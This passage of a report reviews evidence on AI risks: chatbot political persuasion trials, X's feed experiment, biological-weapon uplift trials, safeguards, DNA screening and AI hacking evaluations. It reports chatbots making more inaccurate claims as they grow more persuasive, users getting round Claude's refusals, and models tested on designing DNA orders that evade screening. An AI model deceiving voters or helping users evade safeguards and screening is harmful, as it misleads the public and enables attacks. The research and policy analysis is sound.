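Some chatbots were much more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were slightly more persuasive, and a model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points further. Post-training, which developers do after a model has learned from large amounts of text, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size.

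For their own post-training, the researchers trained a scoring model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This made the open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive. Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August version of GPT-4o.

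That result is worrying because malicious users could run such a model unobserved. But the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service on 56,283 conversations with recorded changes of opinion. Malicious users would have to collect similar data. The AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts from its later persuasion experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

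The researchers also tested eight sets of instructions for the chatbot, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which a campaigner listens to someone's experiences before arguing. Telling it to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. The moral and deep-canvassing approaches did worse than both. Across the experiments, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues found something similar in Canada, where the pro-Poilievre bot raised the share of people who would vote for him by 7.2 points, but by only 2.5 points when it was told to avoid facts and evidence.

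These facts were often wrong. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate overall, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other instructions. The combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

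The persuasion does not seem to have come from the falsehoods. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. David Rand, who worked on both the British and US studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are no more compelling than the truth. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of good ones and start making false ones.

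Lin and colleagues report in their abstract that, in all three countries, the bots arguing for right-wing candidates made less accurate claims. The researchers had used another AI system to check accuracy, so they asked 801 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to judge its verdicts on 80 statements from the US experiment. On average, the panel agreed with the verdict on every statement. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai conclude that a model can spread more falsehoods for one side than for the other even when instructed to be truthful.

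### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders. The study included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of the skilled ones. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

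| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
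| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to give information | About 13 |

No human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

The AI's advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages and wait as long as a debater would, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants could not recognise false claims. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

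The chat format probably disadvantaged the human persuaders somewhat, because they couldn't paste in text or start typing while the other person was writing, and real campaigners can do both. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, whereas people often hear about politics from friends.

A separate experiment tested whether the AI could also change what people did. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Giving away a few pence of a bonus is easier than changing a vote, but the experiment did measure an action rather than a survey answer.

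The effects shrank considerably over time. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, 2,782 participants rated the same issues again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, which is the longest of its kind. It suggests that one conversation has a small lasting effect. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations over a year would add up, and that scenario is closer to what Amodei fears from personal AI agents.

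### Messages for one person and messages for everyone

Experiments give little support to the worry about microtargeting, which accounts for much of the concern about AI persuasion. Microtargeting means using personal data to write a different message for each voter. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) gave some chatbots each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. On average, this personalization made the chatbots 0.43 points more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 wrote for individual readers were no more persuasive than its generic ones.

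*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared tailored and interactive messages with a single generic message in two US experiments. All the messages changed opinions, but neither tailoring nor interaction added much. The result on interaction conflicts with the British finding that conversations are at least 41% more persuasive than written messages. One possible reason is that the British experiments were large enough to detect differences that smaller ones would miss.

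There is at least one contrary result. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found in four studies that political adverts worked better when they matched the reader's personality. Adverts are short, so a well-chosen tone may matter more in them than in a nine-minute argument. A chatbot also adapts to some extent without any personal data, because it answers the objections the person types. A campaign might therefore gain more from conversations than from buying a database. But if it already has the database, using it to gain even half a point would add almost no cost.

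### Using a chatbot to moderate opinions

The same technique can bring people's political views closer together. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) asked 811 Americans in December 2024 how much the US should support Ukraine, on a scale from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). Some then talked for up to six minutes with a version of GPT-4o that tried to move them to 4 (keep support at its current level). This reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group. The effect was still statistically significant a month later, in a survey designed to look unrelated.

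The comparison may slightly overstate the chatbot's effect. The control group talked to a bot instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinions, which may have pushed some of them in the opposite direction. In August 2025, Walter ran a second experiment on immigration with 838 people, comparing the chatbot with human persuaders and a plain list of arguments. All three reduced polarisation by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them.

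Polarisation here means distance from the middle of the scale, whereas in Kunievsky's model it means an even split between two sides. Walter's chatbot could therefore reduce one kind and increase the other. The "moderate" answer on Ukraine was also existing government policy, so a government could use the same method to make people content with its current policies. Walter acknowledges that partisans and foreign adversaries could use the method too. Agreeing more did not make people much warmer towards opponents. In the second experiment, none of the approaches changed how much money participants gave to someone who disagreed with them.

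### What X's feed did to its users

Platform owners already control what users see, so they do not have to persuade anyone to start a conversation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered posts and added others. The researchers, working without X's help, randomly assigned US users to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The experiment was completed by 4,965 people.

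Before the experiment, about a quarter of participants used the chronological feed and the rest used the algorithmic feed. Some in each group switched to the other feed. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with similar users who did not switch.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
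| Considers the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column are. Neither group changed which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party.

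Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations, and people responded by following conservative activists. They kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so their feeds stayed much the same. This fits the data, but the columns also describe different people, and users who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently from those who never left the default. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that liberals moved relatively little, while conservatives and independents moved further to the right.

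The experiment does not show whether Elon Musk, who had bought the company the previous year, was responsible for this. It compared two feeds and had no evidence about why the algorithm ranked posts as it did. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Musk owned it, and the experiment took place about a year before he endorsed Trump. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist whom Science Media Centre Spain also consulted, thinks the effect is a by-product of a system that promotes whatever gets attention, which at that time happened to be conservative content. None of this rules out intent. The experiment does show that the choice of ranking can move opinions on some issues within weeks, so an owner who wanted to influence opinions could do so by changing the ranking.

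In an earlier experiment, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw quite different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. This does not show that feeds have little political influence, as many people concluded, because the experiment only tested turning the algorithm off. Turning off X's algorithm did not change attitudes either. Meta's algorithm may have had its effect years earlier, or it may never have had one. Nobody has published an equivalent test of turning it on.

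### The 2024 elections and a count of votes

Before 2024, when almost half the world's population had elections, many experts predicted a flood of AI disinformation. Guriev (2024) wrote in December that the worst predictions had not come true. Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and agreed, finding that generative AI mattered much less than traditional influences on voters. According to the Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, many of the most influential images of that year showed real events that people had watched live.

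This evidence mostly concerns the fake images and large amounts of AI text that people feared, so it does not contradict the experiments, which tested long conversations. Few voters had such conversations with campaigns in 2024. The evidence also can't rule out small effects, because nobody can identify the cause of a half-point shift in an election result. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns now reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

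Rand told AFP that the effects in the election experiments were large enough to sway a significant proportion of voting decisions, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Whether they could decide an election depends on how many people have the conversation and when. In Wisconsin, for example, about 3.4 million people voted in 2024, and Trump won by about 29,400 votes, or 0.9 percentage points. After the pro-Harris conversation that Lin and colleagues tested, the share of participants who said they would vote for her was 2.13 points higher than before.

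The calculation also assumes that people vote as they say they will, and that every vote Harris gains is one Trump loses, which changes the margin by two. It assumes that a third of the effect remains after a month, as Lin and colleagues estimated for candidate preference, and that 15% remains after five to ten months, roughly the proportion in the 2026 follow-up.

| Time of the conversation | Share of the effect left on election day | Change in the margin per 100,000 conversations | Conversations needed to overturn the result |
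|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | 100% | 4,260 votes | 690,000 |
| A month before | 33% | 1,420 votes | 2.1 million |
| Five to ten months before | 15% | 640 votes | 4.6 million |

Even on the last day, the campaign would need to have a serious conversation with one Wisconsin voter in five. A month earlier it would need to reach three in five, and five months earlier it would need to reach more people than voted. These figures are optimistic because the participants were paid volunteers, while real voters can close the window and the other side could run its own chatbot. Voters can also learn to distrust the chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT changed fewer minds among participants who had read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed.

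In Canada, the pro-Carney bot raised his share of intended votes by 5 points, more than twice the effect in the US, so a campaign would need fewer than half as many conversations. It might need fewer still in a local race or a referendum on an unfamiliar question, because people have weaker opinions and the margin may be only a few hundred votes.

A company whose assistant people already use would have much less trouble reaching voters, and would not have to find 690,000 willing ones in Wisconsin. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and that the companies behind them could decide which positions their models will argue for. But such a company would have to slant everyday answers without users noticing and leaving, and none of these experiments tested whether it could. The closest evidence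 is from X, where seven weeks of a different feed changed people's opinions about issues but not their party loyalty.

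## Trials of AI help with biological weapons

Researchers cannot let volunteers try to make a biological weapon, so they give them harmless tasks that need some of the same knowledge and skill, then measure how much AI helps. Experiments on persuasion can be more direct, because changing a volunteer's opinion does little harm. The biological trials mostly concern malicious users, including the small groups that Amodei warns about, although a government with a weapons programme could use the same models.

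### How an uplift trial works

Like the persuasion experiments, uplift trials usually assign people to groups at random. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI, so the organisers block chatbots and AI search summaries for the comparison group. In the better trials, the graders do not know which group produced which work. Researchers often express the uplift as a ratio, so a value of 2 means that people with AI succeeded twice as often.

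The participants determine which threat a trial tests. Many trials recruit novices, because novices greatly outnumber trained biologists. Others recruit people with doctorates in biology but no experience of weapons. Some organisers also switch off the safeguards that make a public chatbot refuse dangerous requests. This shows the most a model could contribute but overstates the help an ordinary customer would get.

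The task in a trial may be a written test, a written plan or laboratory work with harmless materials, each of which covers only a small part of what an attack requires. An attacker would also have to find money, a place to work and the right supplies, avoid arrest, make enough of the agent and release it effectively. Organisers who provide a fully equipped laboratory remove several of these problems. But an attacker might have years to practise, while volunteers have days or weeks.

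The first sizeable trials found little evidence that AI helped. In 2024, OpenAI reported on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who did written tasks about creating a biological threat. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students' scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same year, RAND, a US research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans written with 2023 AI models and plans written with the internet alone.

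### Novices on computer-based tasks

Results on written tasks were very different two years later. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered mostly multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one long programming task each, with or without AI, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

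Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, though values from 2.63 to 6.87 also fit the data well. On four of the problem sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and novices with AI beat the experts on three.

The comparison with experts favors the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It is also unclear how much the novices contributed. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI help, so a participant could do well by copying an answer without understanding it.

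### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Copying an AI's answers is less useful in laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest public trial of AI help with such work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The researchers focused mainly on three tasks, which they called the core sequence: keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

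Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before the researchers assigned them to groups. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

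Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but only one difference came close to statistical significance: 68.8% of the AI group kept their cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split the work into 22 smaller steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

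Very few people in either group finished, so the main result is weak evidence. The researchers planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result for the core sequence is compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

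Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as successful at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. It is therefore unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made novices five or ten times as successful at such work, but they may have doubled their success. Two of the trial's backers, including an industry body that the leading AI companies belong to, had a representative on its advisory board. They had no authority over the design, and the graders did not know who had used AI.

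### Why written tests and hands-on work disagree

METR (2026) reports that by early 2025, an OpenAI model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. Experts wrote those questions in technical language and included the relevant details, but a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough to get useful advice. A novice also may not recognise a bad answer.

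Some of the skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is also hard to put into words. Biologists call this tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show what to do. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

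However, the AI models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the trial for RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They looked at the step in which participants chose pieces of DNA from a collection and assembled them. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for this step, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished, which suggested that most of them lacked the manual skill.

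Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. The laboratory notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%). Some of the other 31 might have failed at the bench even with the right pieces and method. But choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, so better AI could remove that obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older ones did much worse with badly written questions.

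Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a poor basis for security because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. They base this on their own years in laboratories rather than on an experiment. In the trial, over half the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. This partly supports the paper's argument, but roughly 19 in 20 participants failed to complete the core sequence, which counts against it.

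The AI models tested in the trial are now well over a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which draws on the experience of one of the trial's senior researchers, recommends a new randomised trial every six months. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

### The developers' trials and the safeguards of 2025

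AI companies run smaller trials before they release a model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had internet access, and the other also had Claude, Anthropic's model, without its safeguards. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer errors that would cause the plan to fail.

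Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that compares AI companies' safety practices. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, three of which (DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI) were known for open-weight models.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but could no longer rule it out. Its evidence was mixed. The model outdid experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, short of the company's warning level of 27 and one fewer than an earlier model, according to the system card, Anthropic's report on testing that accompanied the release. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether developers' tests reflect what an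 amateur could do. Anthropic itself calls written trials imperfect stand-ins. The precaution was still reasonable, because the safeguards had little effect on most customers and wrongly leaving them out could have been disastrous.

A year later, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for making a virus. Graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure.

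| Who wrote the procedure | Number of people or runs | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone with extra tools | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable. Nobody wrote a complete procedure, and the best one still had two critical errors. The biologists did no better than the model working alone. The newer Opus 4.6 appears to be worse than Opus 4.5, but the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use their 16 hours and the others had three. The groups were also so small that chance could explain the gap.

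In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to work. They noticed that the model elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas instead of challenging them. More than a dozen specialists also tried to get dangerous help from the model, and the typical specialist thought it saved an expert meaningful time. None rated it as equal to a world-leading expert.

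Later in 2026, Anthropic said its judgement about whether Claude Mythos 5 could help with new kinds of weapons was much less clear than before, and it thought that a version without safeguards could assist well-resourced groups. It made Claude Fable 5, the version for general use, block high-risk work in biology.

### What small samples can rule out

None of the 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote a complete procedure, but the group was too small to show that such biologists could rarely do it. If 22% of such biologists could, a group of 12 would still contain no successes about one time in 20. Showing with the same confidence that the true share is below 1% would take a trial of about 300 people with no successes.

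Comparisons between small groups are even less certain. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift. If four had used AI and all succeeded, while only one of the other four did, chance alone would still produce a split that extreme one time in 14. Researchers usually want that figure to be one in 20 or less. The pilot also used basic tasks, on which everyone did surprisingly well, so AI had little room to help.

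Small trials can detect very large effects, particularly if graders award points instead of recording success or failure. The gap in Anthropic's planning trials was therefore probably real, though its size is uncertain. If a trial with the same number of people had found no difference, the company could have concluded much less.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the barriers to an attack

An attacker needs more than a good plan and competent laboratory work. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had a great deal of money and followers with scientific training. It spent years trying to make biological weapons and tried several times to use them, with no known casualties. It then attacked the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a nerve gas, a chemical weapon, killing 13 people and injuring about 5,800, though it had hoped to kill far more people.

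To see where AI could make the most difference, one can multiply the number of people who want to carry out a biological attack by their chance of getting past each barrier in turn. In an example with invented numbers, over ten years 1,000 novices and 20 trained biologists want to carry out an attack.

| Barrier | Novices who pass | Expected attacks by novices if AI removed this barrier | Biologists who pass | Expected attacks by biologists if AI removed this barrier |
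|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying for long enough | 10% | 0.10 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Make a sound plan | 20% | 0.05 | 60% | 0.01 |
| Get the materials | 25% | 0.04 | 25% | 0.024 |
| Do the laboratory work | 5% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.012 |
| Make enough and release it effectively | 4% | 0.25 | 4% | 0.15 |

With every barrier in place, the expected number of attacks by novices over the decade is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.01, or about one chance in 100. For the biologists, it is 20 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.006.

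Doubling the share of people who get past any one barrier doubles the number who get past them all, so the barrier with the most room for improvement matters most. In this example, perfect planning would multiply the number of successful novices by five, because 20% already manage that step. Perfect laboratory skill would multiply it by 20, and perfect production and release by 25. AI could therefore have the largest effect by lowering the last barrier, which researchers cannot test with volunteers.

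The trial results can be put into the same calculation. If AI made novices 4.16 times as likely to have a sound plan and 1.42 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, their total would rise from 0.01 to about 0.06. This probably overstates the effect, since answering questions accurately is easier than writing a plan that works. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

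The 20 biologists account for more than a third of the total risk in the example because they can already do much of the work. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI amplifies existing expertise, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. The experts Anthropic consulted could already plan largely feasible catastrophes without the model, so help with one remaining barrier might matter more to them than broad help would to a beginner. GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now.

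The calculation is too simple in several ways. It assumes the barriers are independent, but someone who is good at laboratory work is also more likely to make a sound plan, so the true risk is higher than calculated. It also assumes that each person makes only one attempt and that the number of people with intent is fixed, although more might try if they believed AI would help them.

### Refusals, monitoring and open-weight models

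Safeguards lower the overall chance of success through the same multiplication. In the example, cutting the share of novices who can get materials from 25% to 6% would cancel a fourfold improvement in planning.

AI companies try to stop attackers earlier, at the planning stage. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies in real time and block dangerous ones. The company also reviews past conversations, restricts access to unfiltered models and pays people who find ways around the filters. These measures must block dangerous requests without obstructing medical research, which can involve similar requests.

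Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants, who used AI models in 2025, had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Filters have since become stricter, but determined users still get past some of them. In September 2026, according to Digi24, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got around the restrictions after Claude had blocked them. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so a company often cannot tell from the conversation alone whether to call the police. Police in India had earlier investigated an alleged plot whose members had consulted chatbots about a poison, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

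Refusals and monitoring do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models. If Bengio and colleagues are right about how far these models lag behind the best closed ones, anyone could download a model roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4 by the middle of 2026, about a year after Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. Scores on general tests may not reflect skill in biology, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer.

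### Screening orders for DNA

Checks on materials still work when an attacker uses an open-weight model. Companies that make DNA to order for many laboratories can compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists showed they could make a virus chemically. Screening then developed largely as a voluntary effort by companies, with government guidance.

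Governments have begun to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes support from both US parties and parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She expects US rules to spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want American customers. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in moving responsibility to another industry, but the letter was also signed by leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA, which the rules would bind.

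The White House issued a policy on 5 November 2026 that requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order above a minimum length, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

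The main gap in the U.S. DNA screening policy is that it does not apply to privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, points this out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an attacker could look for such a supplier. A later president could also change the policy without asking Congress.

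AI might eventually help attackers get past screening. In 2025, Anthropic tested whether its models could design DNA orders that would both work and pass screening unnoticed. The models sometimes managed one or the other, but never both. Mythos Preview scored lower on the test than two earlier models, although one low score is limited reassurance. The new US policy directs a federal standards agency to test suppliers and their screening systems by trying to get past them. NTI also wants the agency to use AI-designed sequences in these tests. It is asking Congress to combine two bills into a law that would cover every supplier in the US market, whoever the customer is.

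## Hacking with AI in tests and in real attacks

Researchers can test AI's usefulness for hacking more directly than its usefulness for biological weapons. They can build an imitation of a company's network, leave flaws in it and let an AI agent attack it without harming anyone. Real attackers also leave traces on the machines they break into and in the records of the AI companies whose models they use, so investigators can compare the tests with actual attacks.

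A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider can misuse, for example to read private files. An exploit is a program or method that uses the flaw, and a patch is the developer's fix. A full intrusion usually takes many steps. The attacker gets into one machine, looks for passwords, uses them to reach other machines, and then copies or destroys something of value.

### From puzzles to whole networks

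In hacking competitions known as capture the flag, players break into a small, self-contained system to find a hidden piece of text. Developers and government institutes test AI models on similar puzzles because the puzzles are easy to mark. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body whose researchers worked on the persuasion experiments, sorts its puzzles into four levels. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually need a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

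AISI tracks progress by the length of puzzle a model can solve 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the puzzles and estimated the rest. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle puzzles that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. The first rate means roughly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold.

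Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest puzzles on every attempt, though each would take an expert eight hours or more, so the puzzles were too easy to show its limit. Six puzzles are also a small sample, so AISI could not tell whether progress had sped up again or two unusually good models had arrived together.

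A separate study by Lyptus Research, summarised in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, used 291 tasks and estimated that these capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Results depended heavily on how much computing a model could use. When GPT-5.3 Codex could process ten million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) instead of two million, the length of the tasks it could solve half the time rose from about three hours of expert work to more than ten.

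Puzzles leave out the long sequence of steps in an intrusion, so AISI also built two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an AI agent has to attack from start to finish. In "The Last Ones", the agent attacks a company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" has seven steps and ends in an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs machinery in a plant. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing used for an attempt improved the results by a similar amount, with no sign of levelling off.

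Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI agents could not reliably carry out long attacks on their own, but that judgement soon became outdated. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks when the model appeared in April. A newer version of the model then completed the test The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

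An agent that succeeds in three of ten attempts is unreliable, but an attacker who can try again needs less reliability than an employer does. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 97%. On a real network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm that ends the campaign. AISI's ranges have no such alarms and no staff defending them, and the agent starts with access to the network. The February judgement is therefore out of date for small, undefended networks. The tests don't show whether it still holds for well-defended ones, but AISI is now adding active defences to its ranges.

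### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent. The company spent ten days tracing the activity and closing accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

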